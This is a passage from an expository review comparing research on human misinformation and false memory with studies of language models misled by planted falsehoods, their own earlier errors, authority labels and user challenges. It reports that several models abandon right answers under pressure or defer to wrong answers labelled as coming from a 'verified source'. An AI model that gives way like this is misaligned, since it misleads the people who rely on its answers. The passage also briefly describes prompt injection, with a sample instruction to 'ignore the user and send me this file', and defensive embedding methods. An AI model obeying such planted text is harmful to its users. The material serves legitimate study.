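But nobody can warn a witness about a rumour before knowing that she will hear it. Blank and Launay therefore combined 25 papers in which the warning came after the misinformation, just before the memory test. Eight of the papers allowed a full comparison of right answers with and without a warning:

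| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Details without misinformation | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Details with misinformation | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Gap | 23.2 points | 8.1 points |

Late warnings therefore removed about two thirds of the gap. Most of the reduction came from better answers about the details with misinformation. The other 3.3 points came from worse answers about the remaining details, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

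Blank and Launay's main measure is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer without misinformation divided by the odds with it. Warnings lowered this ratio from 3.40 to 1.47, and lowered a similar ratio for reporting the false detail from 4.84 to 2.10. Blank and Launay describe both as reductions to 43% of the original size, but this understates how well the warnings worked. An odds ratio of 1 means the misinformation had no effect, so even a perfect warning would have lowered the first ratio only to 1, which is 29% of 3.40.

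The warnings ranged from saying that a text might contain errors to naming the false detail. More specific warnings did not reliably work better, but only two papers tested the most specific kind, and their results differed. In three papers, the researchers explained why they had planted false details, and no measurable misinformation effect remained, though this result was weaker in a stricter analysis.

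Specificity made a clearer difference in an experiment on the continued influence effect, in which people keep using a falsehood after its retraction. Psychologists gave 125 students 14 messages about a minibus accident. An early message said that the passengers were elderly people returning to their nursing home, and for four of the five groups a later one withdrew this. The students then answered questions such as why it had been hard to get the passengers out. The researchers counted how often each student's answers relied on the passengers being old:

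| What the group read | Average number of references |
|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.06 |
| Retraction | 4.04 |
| Retraction, after a general warning that the media don't always check facts | 3.36 |
| Retraction, after a specific warning about continued influence | 2.12 |
| Retraction saying that the passengers were college hockey players | 2.22 |

A specific warning, which explained the effect to students in advance, worked about as well as giving them a new account of who was on the bus. Neither reduced how many other facts they remembered. The warning also told students not to rely on outdated information, which may account for some of its benefit. In a second experiment, students who received both the specific warning and the new account made an average of 1.04 references to the outdated information, and 17 of 42 made at least one. Students who read from the start that hockey players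 were on the bus made none.

A warning can also fail completely. In *Individual Differences in Disqualifying Monitoring Underlie False Recognition*, Ball, Robison and colleagues (2021) had students study lists of related words. People who study "bed", "rest" and "tired" often later recognise "sleep", which was not on the list. In another task, people who have seen "nosebleed" and "skydive" may think they saw "nosedive". The researchers explained this kind of error to 201 students before they studied the words and told them to look out for the missing ones, while another 245 got no warning.

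The two groups were about equally good at telling the false words from the studied ones. On a scale where 0 means no ability to tell them apart, the scores for lists of related words were 0.64 with the warning and 0.60 without it. The warned students more often said they had rejected a false word by recalling the studied ones, so the warning seems to have changed their approach without improving their accuracy. Students who were better at source monitoring made fewer errors with or without a warning.

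This result isn't typical, since Ball and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which warnings before study reduced errors with related words. But it may be relevant to a model's own errors, because the false word comes from the student's own associations. These students had no misleading text to distrust, unlike a witness who can be suspicious of a particular report.

### Warning models in advance

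Timing could matter for models too. In most language models, the internal state at each token depends only on the text up to that point. A warning can therefore change how the model processes a falsehood only if the warning comes first. A later warning can still change how the model uses the falsehood afterward.

In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a warning that came before the errors. They took 400 maths questions and added plausible but wrong equations to the user's message. In one condition, the system message included an instruction to correct any misinformation, with examples of how to do so. They scored each model only on questions it had answered correctly in a first run without the wrong equations. In a second run without those equations, the models still scored below 100% because their answers varied between runs.

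| Model | No wrong equations | Wrong equations | Wrong equations and instruction to correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 95.2% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.4% | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.3% | 38.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 40.7% | 26.8% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 88.2% | 55.8% | 55.0% |
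| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.9% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The instruction clearly helped Llama 3.2 90B and harmed Llama 3.2 1B. For the other six models, the 95% confidence intervals with and without it overlap. Even Llama 3.2 90B recovered only 31% of the accuracy it had lost. In Blank and Launay's studies, late warnings recovered 11.8 of the 23.2 points, or about half, that people had lost on details they were misinformed about, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

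The models' written reasoning suggests why the gains were small. The instruction raised the share of cases in which they tried to correct the wrong equations from 14.5% to 83%, but about two fifths of the attempts made with the instruction left some errors in place or added new ones. This may be why the smallest model got worse, since a poor correction can spoil a solution when the model would otherwise have ignored the wrong equation.

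Feng and colleagues also tried the opposite instruction, telling the models to follow everything in the user's message. This changed most models' accuracy by only a few points. Without that instruction, the models seem to have already treated the equations largely as part of the task, which is one possible reason a model might follow a planted falsehood.

### Telling a model to disregard what came before

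In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) gave the instruction after the falsehood. They started with factual questions that a model had answered correctly in both of two wordings. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer in up to four messages, first contradicting the model, then asserting the claim confidently, repeating it and appealing to authority. Once the model accepted the wrong answer, the researchers saved the conversation and asked the question again, telling the model to answer from its own knowledge, "disregarding any prior claims".

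When told to disregard earlier claims, Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer in 16 of 46 cases with the full conversation in the transcript. It was right in 42 when the researchers replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, so the instruction fell far short of removing the claims' influence on this model. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same test showed no reliable difference between the two histories. Every version of the test included the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether it helped at all.

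A model can also stop repeating a falsehood without giving the right answer. In an earlier run of this test with five models, 68 of 126 answers after the full conversation were right, 20 clearly repeated the false claim, and in 36 the model hedged or declined to answer. Counting only repetitions of the falsehood would make the models look much more reliable than they were.

In that earlier run, the researchers also removed all the user's arguments but kept the original question and the model's right answer. Llama 3.2 3B then answered correctly in only 23 of 46 cases, compared with 42 when the history was empty. The transcript no longer contained a falsehood for the model to follow. The model may have taken "any prior claims" to include its own right answer. It may also have read the repeated question as a sign that the answer was wrong.

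Identifying the wrong answer avoids this ambiguity, but it may not be enough. Cheng and colleagues found that failed attempts still influenced the models they tested, even after a warning of this kind. A model also has to find the right answer, and a warning that only identifies the error doesn't supply it.

### Asking a model to check itself

A user who doesn't know whether an answer is wrong can ask the model to check it. In their running-total task, Sinha and colleagues required the model to check its previous total at every turn and, if necessary, add up all the earlier values again before adding the new one.

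With the checks, Gemma 3, writing out its steps, was more accurate in the early turns. But the checks took up so much text that it filled its context window sooner, and its accuracy then fell more sharply than without them. Qwen3's reasoning models gained almost nothing. They had not shown self-conditioning in the main experiment, so the checks had less to fix, and the models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

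The amount of computation needed for checking grows quickly with the length of the task. A model that recalculates its total at every turn has to do 5,050 additions over 100 turns instead of 100. The recalculation can also be less reliable than the single addition it is meant to check. If each addition is right 99.9% of the time, a model will add up 100 values without a mistake only about 90% of the time. A model that used its recalculated total would then sometimes replace a right total with a wrong one.

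Tsui added "Wait" to the model's own message, but a chatbot user can usually only reply to a finished answer. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested three such replies. They gave five models 2,511 school maths problems that had a solution and 2,600 that did not, for example because information was missing. After each answer, the user wrote "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure that its particular answer was correct, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?" The researchers chose 36 because it was not the right answer to any of the problems.

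The user challenged right and wrong answers alike. The table gives the results for the problems with a solution, with ranges covering the different challenges:

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | Up to 62% |

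GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely abandoned right answers or corrected wrong ones. The DeepSeek model, which learned to reason from a larger model, corrected most of its wrong answers but also abandoned a third or more of its right ones. Yang and Jia note that reasoning models often retract answers, but also keep exploring alternatives when they don't need to. The study did not test how often the models changed their answers when simply asked the question again, so some of the changes might have happened without a challenge.

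Mistral kept 64% of its right answers after "Are you sure?" and 92% when the user named the answer in question. The wording affected the other models much less on the solvable problems.

Like the retraction about the hockey players, the third challenge offered an alternative, but this one, 36, was false. GPT-4o did not tend to adopt 36, while the other four models gave it more often than after the other challenges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 36 1,127 times on the problems without a solution. It corrected only 13% of its wrong answers to these problems when the user suggested 36, compared with between a third and a half after the other two challenges. A correct alternative can help a model, but a user who guesses may introduce a new error.

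### When a warning does more harm than good

Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, and a user challenges all of them. The model corrects half of its 20 wrong answers, gaining ten right ones, but also changes 15% of its 80 right answers to wrong ones, losing 12. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though the model was more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

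In general, if a is the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that the challenge repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils, then

accuracy after the challenge = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r.

This is higher than a only when a is below r/(r + s). In the example, that limit is 0.5/0.65, or about 77%. A model that started at 60% accuracy would therefore improve to 71% after the same challenge.

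In Lachenmaier and colleagues' study, challenges lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy on solvable problems and raised it on unsolvable ones. The model got 95% of the solvable problems right at first, so the challenges could spoil many right answers but correct few wrong ones. The rates in the table imply that its accuracy fell to just over 60%, though the paper's appendix gives 37%, which doesn't fit those rates. On the unsolvable problems, where the right response was to say there was no solution, its accuracy rose from 18% to 54%.

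Blank and Launay's averages imply a similar limit for people. Warnings raised accuracy by 11.8 points on details that witnesses had been misinformed about and lowered it by 3.3 points on the others. If that drop is real, a warning improves a witness's overall accuracy only when misinformation affects more than about 22% of the details in the interview.

A user can make the model abandon fewer right answers by challenging only answers there is some reason to doubt, since these are less likely to be right. A general warning in the system message applies to every answer, so it improves accuracy only if it makes very few right answers wrong. Huang and colleagues found that false facts carried over into about 4% of GPT-5.2's replies in a sample of real conversations. Suppose those were the only errors and a warning corrected half of them. The warning would still lower overall accuracy if it introduced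 errors into more than about 2% of the remaining replies.

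## Does marking the source of a statement help?

A warning makes people and models doubt true statements along with false ones. Attention to sources could be more selective, because a witness who knows which details she only read about can reject those and keep the rest. Psychologists have tried several ways to direct people's attention to sources. For models, researchers have changed the role tag on a false statement, added a label in words, or built a source signal into the model.

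### Asking people where a memory came from

Lindsay and Johnson (1989) showed people a picture and then had them read a description that mentioned things the picture didn't contain. Some then took a recognition test, answering yes or no to whether each thing had been in the picture, and they often said yes to things they had only read about. Others had to say where they remembered each thing from, with the picture and the text among the options. On this test the effect disappeared.

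A 1999 study, *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults*, found the same pattern in 128 older people. Participants wrote their own description of the scene after reading the text, so the misled ones could repeat the false details in their own words. The misled participants still made no more errors than the control group when asked about sources.

On a yes-or-no test, people may say yes because an item seems familiar. A question about the source makes them look for a more specific memory, such as a visual detail or having read the word. It also lets them correctly report that they remember a detail from the text. The question can only help if they still remember enough to tell the sources apart. Lindsay and Johnson gave people the text right after the picture, whereas a real witness may testify years later. In Zaragoza and Lane's experiments, people often said they had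 seen suggested details even when asked specifically whether they had seen them.

Lindsay (1990) tested whether people can disregard a source after being told it is wrong. People saw slides of a theft and later heard a misleading account of it. Before the memory test, they were told that the account contained no right answers to the questions and that they should report nothing from it. When the account came two days after the slides and just before the test, people mostly rejected the false details. When it came right after the slides and two days before the test, they still reported some of them as things they had seen. A wish to please the experimenter can't explain these errors, because anyone who remembered hearing a detail in the account had a reason to leave it out. Misled people also remembered fewer of the real details, and knowing the source of a false detail doesn't bring back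 the real one.

### Teaching people about sources

Drawing attention to sources may also help when an entire event is invented. Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, interviewed 52 young adults about two real and two false childhood events each, such as running away or being in a car accident, chosen with their parents' help. By the third interview, participants believed or remembered 27% of the false events if the interviewer had made only mild suggestions, and 56% if the interviewer had pressed them.

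In a fourth interview, the researchers told participants that a memory can come from other sources, such as a photograph or a relative's story. In a fifth, they told them that people can form false memories. The rates then fell to about 15% and 25%, where they had been after the first interview, and memories of true events changed less. A year later, after the researchers had explained the deception, the rate was 5%. Everyone heard the explanations in both the fourth and fifth interviews, so we can't attribute the drop to attention to sources alone.

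Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025), in *Trained but still tricked*, found no such benefit when the falsehood seemed to come from the participants themselves. Participants, mostly students, first marked which of 20 childhood events had happened to them. A week later, the researchers showed each participant five events the participant had supposedly confirmed. The participant had in fact denied one of them, such as breaking something valuable in a shop. Of the 294 participants, 18.4% then said they believed or remembered the event they had denied.

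The next day, about half were trained with a video about memory errors and three exercises, with feedback, in distinguishing what they had seen from what they had heard or imagined. The control group learned about musical instruments and played Tetris. Afterwards, 25.5% of the trained group and 25.2% of the control group accepted the false event. Bücken and colleagues suggest that people found the false event hard to question because there was no outside source to suspect.

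This is the closest human counterpart to a wrong answer that a developer puts under a model's own tag. But most of those who accepted the event believed it had happened without clearly remembering it. That belief may be reasonable for someone who trusts the researchers' record of last week's answers. The final test also asked people how strongly they believed and remembered each event, not where the memory came from, so they could answer without using what they had just learned.

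Other results are mixed. Bücken and colleagues describe two experiments by Spearing and colleagues in which a video about memory errors raised accuracy on misleading details, from 59% to 64% in one and from 56% to 62% in the other. The effect may be larger in young children, who are still learning to track sources. Thierry and Spence studied 36 children aged three and four, training some to tell live events from events on video and giving the rest practice in plain recognition. The source-trained children later answered misleading yes-or-no questions about other events more accurately.

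### Moving an error to another role

An experimenter can change the apparent source of a statement shown to a model without changing its wording. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) did this with nine models in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's written reasoning and kept only problems where the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to check its reasoning and explicitly identify any wrong result. In some conditions, a new message before this request repeated the claim. The message came from the user, a calculator tool, or the system under the label "memory", which agents use for stored notes.

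The table shows how often the models identified the claim as wrong, in 30 problems per row:

| Model and task | Only in its own reasoning | Repeated by the user | Repeated by the calculator | Repeated as "memory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
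| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 67% | 73% | 67% | 90% |

At least one outside role clearly raised the rate at which models flagged errors in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. In the other two, the models already flagged most errors in their own reasoning.

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B usually reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Llama flagged none of the maths errors in its own reasoning, yet its final answer was right in 70% of those problems. It was right in 80% when the user repeated the error and in 57% when the error was presented as "memory". With only 30 problems, differences of this size could be due to chance. Qwen was right in 77% to 87% of problems, depending on the condition. The transcript may have made the right answer easier to reach, because the researchers had added the error to reasoning that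 the model had first written without it.

The main experiment therefore provides no clear evidence that changing the role reduces contamination, but a smaller test suggests that it does. On problems it had solved correctly, Qwen2.5 72B adopted a wrong claim in about 83% of cases when the claim was in its own reasoning, but in at most 3.3% when it came from another role. The model followed its own errors much more often here than in the main experiment, possibly because the instructions were different.

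The outside roles might also have helped only because they repeated the error just before the request to check. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 72B on the maths problems. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the flagging rate only from 17% to 23%. Setting the copy apart with brackets, the word "NOTE" or simple tags raised it to between 33% and 40%. When the copy was in a system message, the rate was 30% under a meaningless label, "xqzy", compared with 63% under "retrieved" and 70% under "memory". For this model, then, the system role alone did no better than brackets, and the wording of the label mattered much more. Putting the copy in the user's message gave a rate of 43%, only slightly higher than with the simple tags.

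Chen and colleagues explain the failure differently from Tsui, who treated the word "Wait" as a trigger for an ability the model already had. When they put "Wait" before the wrong claim in the user's message, models flagged the claim more often than without it in only two of the 12 combinations. They conclude that the role matters and the word is incidental. In their view, models can check a claim in their own reasoning but haven't learned to single it out and reject it, as they do with someone else's claim.

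The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Tsui added "Wait" to the model's own message, which made it continue when it would otherwise have stopped. In the newer experiment the model had to write a reply anyway, so adding the word could change less. Tsui also counted correct final answers, and by that measure the newer experiment found no reliable difference between the roles. That is consistent with the idea that part of the blind spot Tsui reported comes from the error's position at the end of a finished answer.

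Changing the role is not yet a practical remedy. The experimenters knew which claim was wrong, and a developer who knew that could delete or correct it instead. Software could repeat every doubtful step as a user message, but the models might then reject some correct steps too. Chen and colleagues did not test correct steps.

### Labels that raise or lower trust

A label in words can indicate how far to trust a message as well as who sent it. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of false statements, such as that water is highly toxic, written in the style of Twitter posts, blogs, news reports and research papers. ChatGPT's accuracy on questions about the statement itself fell from over 95% to 33%. On loosely related questions, such as whether life began in water, it fell to 53%. ChatGPT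 and two open models, Vicuna and Alpaca, were less accurate when the format was more credible.

The formats differed in text as well as apparent source, so a research paper may have misled the models because it gave more detail. In a test on opinions, Bian and colleagues varied the source label itself. An opinion influenced ChatGPT and Vicuna less when it was labeled as coming from "your enemy", so a label can also lower trust.

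In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) found that newer models can be very sensitive to such labels. They asked trivia questions and added a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note changed between 45% and 88% of answers that had been right without it. In all five open models, the same wrong answer did the least damage when it was phrased as a tentative suggestion and the most when it was attributed to a verified source.

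A user who claimed to be an expert and "pretty sure" of the wrong answer usually had less effect. That comparison is a little unfair to the source, since "verified" promises more than "pretty sure". But Kumar and Chopra also found that the two kinds of deference partly depend on different things inside the models. They measured how a model's internal state changed, on average, when a source or a user endorsed a wrong answer, and treated each average change as a direction. They then removed one direction at a time:

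h′ = h − (h · v)v,

where h is the internal state, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and h · v measures how far the state points that way. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often three models gave the endorsed wrong answer:

| Model | Direction removed | Source endorses the wrong answer | User endorses the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
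| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction did little to stop the models from following a false source, so a developer who trains a model not to give in to users can't assume it will also resist a false search result. In OLMo 3.1, however, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did.

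In another experiment on the same three models, Kumar and Chopra left the text unchanged and shifted the internal signal for a source towards the signal for a user. This removed 55% to 61% of the difference between how strongly the source and the user influenced the answer. The models therefore use information about sources, but here it made them more likely to accept a falsehood.

Removing a related direction, which tracks endorsement by a source, reduced Qwen3.5's agreement with false sources on trivia questions from 42.7% to 5.2%. Agreement fell less in three other open models, and Gemma 4 hardly changed. Kumar and Chopra didn't check whether the models still learned from correct sources afterwards. If the models no longer did, the method would prevent some errors but leave others uncorrected.

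Attributing a claim to someone may also fail to stop it from spreading. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, had four models write short news articles over five rounds from a mixture of true and false accounts. From the third round, the models received either the previous round's articles or an equal amount of outside material. By the last round, the complete false claim appeared 7.29 percentage points more often with the returned articles than with the outside material, but the articles endorsed it 8.33 points less often. In this case, reporting a false claim as something people are saying reduces how often the models assert it, but the next writer still receives the whole claim.

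### A source signal on every token

Researchers have also attached the source to every token. Role tags, by contrast, appear only at the edge of a message, and labels in words are more text for the model to interpret. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The word "Noah" normally starts with the same embedding whether it comes from the user or from a web page, so the model has to infer its source from the surrounding text.

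Instructional segment embeddings, a method from 2024, add a second list of numbers that depends on the kind of text:

starting state = embedding of the token + embedding of its segment.

Each token gets an embedding that marks its segment, such as the developer's instructions, the user's message or outside data. The model learns these embeddings during further training. Every token of a web page, for example, carries the embedding for outside data from the first layer on.

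ASIDE, a method from 2025, rotates the embeddings of data by 90 degrees and leaves those of instructions unchanged, which adds no parameters to learn. In two dimensions, the rotation turns (a, b) into (−b, a), so a token embedded at (3, 1) in an instruction would be at (−1, 3) in a document. The rotation preserves each embedding's length and its relation to other rotated embeddings, so it keeps the information while making the two kinds of text distinguishable. The model still needs further training to use the difference.

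Both methods aim to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a document, such as "ignore the user and send me this file". Recognising the document as data can help a model ignore the instruction. False statements are a different problem, because a model should still use the facts in a document whose instructions it ignores. Kumar and Chopra point out that a model could refuse a document's instruction and still accept its false account of the task. The original tests of these methods concern instructions, and there seems to be no published test of whether either method makes a model less likely to rely on a factual error, its own or anyone else's.

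Marking every token with its source might help, because a model could lose track of a tag at the start of a long message more easily. But many models already mark their own messages internally, and they can still follow their own errors. A stronger signal would help mainly if models go wrong because they lose track of who said what. Models would also need training in which the source of a statement predicts whether it is true, because existing methods teach them which text to obey.

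### Being asked to use the source

Chen and colleagues labeled wrong claims as "memory" in every condition and changed only what they told the model to do with them. Qwen2.5 72B adopted the wrong claim in 3.3% of cases, both by default and when told to verify the memory before using it. The rate rose to 70% when they told the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it.

Asking models to check for errors had a more uneven effect. In the main experiment, the models continued their work without correcting any of the errors. When asked to look for errors in their own reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 53% of them, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged none of the maths errors. Qwen2.5 72B flagged between 10% and 33%, depending on which of five wordings the request used. Vaguer prompts, such as a reminder that previous thoughts may contain errors, produced rates of 0% to 23%. However, the researchers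 counted only errors that the model named, and some of the vaguer prompts didn't ask it to name them.

Lindsay and Johnson's finding therefore applies best to language models, out of the human findings. Their participants could often tell what they had read from what they had seen, but used that knowledge only when the question called for it. Models likewise have role tags throughout a conversation, and how they treat a marked statement depends heavily on their instructions. The parallel is indirect because the instructions to models concerned checking and trust, while people had to name the source. A closer test would ask a model who made each relevant statement, and on what basis, before it answers the question.

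## Can reasoning and training make a model robust to its own errors?

Besides using warnings and source labels to change what a model reads, developers can let it reason before it answers or train it to handle errors better. The strongest evidence that these approaches can work comes from the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues. Wrong totals in the history made Qwen3 models less accurate at turn 100 when they answered directly, but not when they reasoned first, even if every earlier total was wrong.

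### Why reasoning may have helped

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as right answers instead of accurate predictions of the next token. This may weaken a model's tendency to continue patterns in its transcript. The second is that the software removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so less of the history could influence the new calculation.

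Gemma 3 models prompted to write out their steps still did worse after a history of errors. Comparing them with the Qwen3 models doesn't settle the matter, because the two families were trained differently and only the Gemma transcripts included faulty working that a program had generated for the earlier turns.

| | Earlier working removed | Earlier working kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained to reason | No self-conditioning | Not tested |
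| Gemma 3, prompted to write steps | Stopped writing steps | Self-conditioning |

To separate the two reasons, researchers could let a reasoning model run until it makes its own mistakes, then have it continue from there with and without the reasoning behind its wrong totals. Repeating this with correct totals would show how much of any difference came from the extra text. If wrong totals did harm only when the reasoning behind them stayed in the transcript, removing that reasoning must have protected Qwen3. For the bottom left cell, researchers could begin each of Gemma's replies with the first words of a calculation so that it couldn't skip the steps. Whether removing reasoning protects a model matters more now than in 2025, because GPT-5.6 and recent Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default.

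The Qwen3 models may also have kept giving wrong totals, since turn accuracy ignores inherited errors. Sinha and colleagues report that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. This is puzzling, because a model that ignored its last total would have to add up all 100 values again, and turn accuracy would then count the true total as a failure. The models probably used the last total without checking it. If so, reasoning prevented induced errors but did not correct the inherited error.

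Some reasoning models could also avoid the inherited error by adding up all the values again. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many values in a single turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120.

### Reasoning models that still follow errors

When Nam and colleagues repeated a geometry question after two wrong answers under the assistant's tag, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 65% to 38%, even though it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell only from 85% to 79%. Cheng and colleagues found that one failed attempt in the transcript lowered Qwen3-32B's success rate on the Game of 24 by 35 percentage points.

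The tasks differ in several ways that could explain this. In the running-total task, an old total is never a plausible answer to the next question, but when the user repeats a question, the old answer is a candidate for the new one. Adding one number is also easier than the geometry questions, a third of which Gemini got wrong even with nothing earlier in the transcript. If Gemini can't settle a question through its own reasoning, an answer already in the transcript may influence the one it gives. Finally, the Qwen3 models could write up to 32,000 tokens per turn, about 16 times Gemini's reasoning limit.

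Reasoning also does little to prevent some errors. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long dialogues, includes tasks in which a model should wait until certain conditions are met before acting. Models often did not wait, and turning on their reasoning mode brought only small gains.

No one seems to have published a test of self-conditioning on reasoning models released in the second half of 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July, still lost accuracy when users split their questions over several messages, but that test didn't isolate the effect of the model's own errors. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), published in November, is relevant but used older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 12B, none of them a reasoning model.

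### Practice at correcting a step

If exposure bias is part of the problem, training on text that shows how to recover from mistakes should help. Such text is rare because people usually delete their errors before they publish, so Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) made their own in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated maths problems that are solved one quantity per step. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity that depends on others the model hasn't worked out yet.

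Before each step, the researchers inserted a false start of this kind with probability p and, right after it, a marker meaning "go back". After each insertion, they drew again with the same probability, so each correct step came with an average of p/(1 − p) false starts, or one at p = 0.5. They trained the models in the usual way, to predict every token, including those in the false starts.

The training problems needed at most 15 operations, but the researchers tested the models on problems that needed up to 23. On the hardest of these, accuracy was 78% after error-free training and 94% after training with p = 0.5. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the more accurate one saw fewer problems.

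Despite training on mistakes, the models seldom made them unless p was very high. Suppose a solution could continue with either of two right steps or any of eight wrong ones. At p = 0.5, each right step has a 25% chance of coming next in the training text, and each wrong one has about a 6% chance. A model that learns these probabilities and picks the most likely step will choose a right one.

Ye and colleagues conclude that detecting an error is easy and correcting it is hard. Even after error-free training, a model's internal state showed whether it was ready to compute a given quantity, and a simple detector could read this with 99% accuracy. Yet making the model redo every step the detector flagged raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. The contrast is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The detector flagged only about 60% of the model's actual errors, and a perfect detector improved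 accuracy considerably more, so detection was still part of the difficulty.

Teaching a model to correct its mistakes later in training was hard. The researchers first trained a model on error-free data, then fine-tuned it on corrected mistakes using LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. This worked much less well than including the corrected mistakes from the start. Fine-tuning all the weights did work, but took at least as much compute as starting over. Tsui had more success with fine-tuning on correction traces, perhaps because Llama 3.1 8B's original training text already contained many corrections.

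In this method, the correction always comes right after the error, within the same answer. In *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025) make corrections at an even shorter range. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to go back and redraw a recent token based on the one that follows it, which improved its reasoning and coding scores by 5% to 10%. Neither method teaches a model what to do about a wrong answer from an earlier turn.

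### Rewarding a better second attempt

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models on a second turn. The model solved a maths problem, received a message that its solution might contain an error, and tried again. The message was the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

They first tried ordinary fine-tuning of Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of corrections. The last two columns of the table give shares of all problems:

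| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right solutions left unchanged | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Without training, the model's second attempt made its answers worse overall. Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right solutions mostly stopped it from changing right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples of right solutions left unchanged stopped it from changing its answers at all.

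Fixed examples have another weakness. As training went on, the model became better at correcting first attempts by the original model but much worse at correcting its own. Training had changed its first attempts, so it had different mistakes to correct.

The researchers' own method, SCoRe, therefore has the model make both attempts itself throughout training. An answer checker supplies feedback, but only during training. Rewarding right answers on both attempts can fail, because the model can do well by improving its first attempt and then repeating it. To avoid this, SCoRe trains the model in two stages. The first stage rewards a right second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improving from the first to the second.

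Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction in maths by 15.6 percentage points over the untrained model. But the untrained model's second attempt was 11.2 points worse than its first, so the model trained with SCoRe did only about 4.4 points better on its second attempt than on its first. Fine-tuning on pairs had already achieved a gain of 1.8 points, about 2.6 points less than SCoRe. SCoRe also depends on a message saying there may be an error, which most users wouldn't send at every turn.

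### Training with errors in the transcript

Nam and colleagues trained models on conversations that already contained wrong answers. The model saw a multiple-choice question along with wrong answers to it and earned a reward for choosing the right option. The comparison models received the same kind of reinforcement learning without the wrong answers. The researchers then tested all the models with three wrong answers under the assistant's tag. The table shows average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge and three of social reasoning:

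| Model | Tests | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Knowledge | 22% | 29% | 46% |
| | Social | 15% | 25% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Knowledge | 40% | 39% | 43% |
| | Social | 43% | 46% | 63% |
| Qwen3 4B | Knowledge | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| | Social | 46% | 47% | 65% |

Nam and colleagues reported an average gain of 43% over ordinary training, or 60% when the wrong answer came from the user, but the gains were very uneven. On the GPQA science questions, three errors had cut Qwen3 4B's score from 41% to 17%, and training with errors raised it only to 18%.

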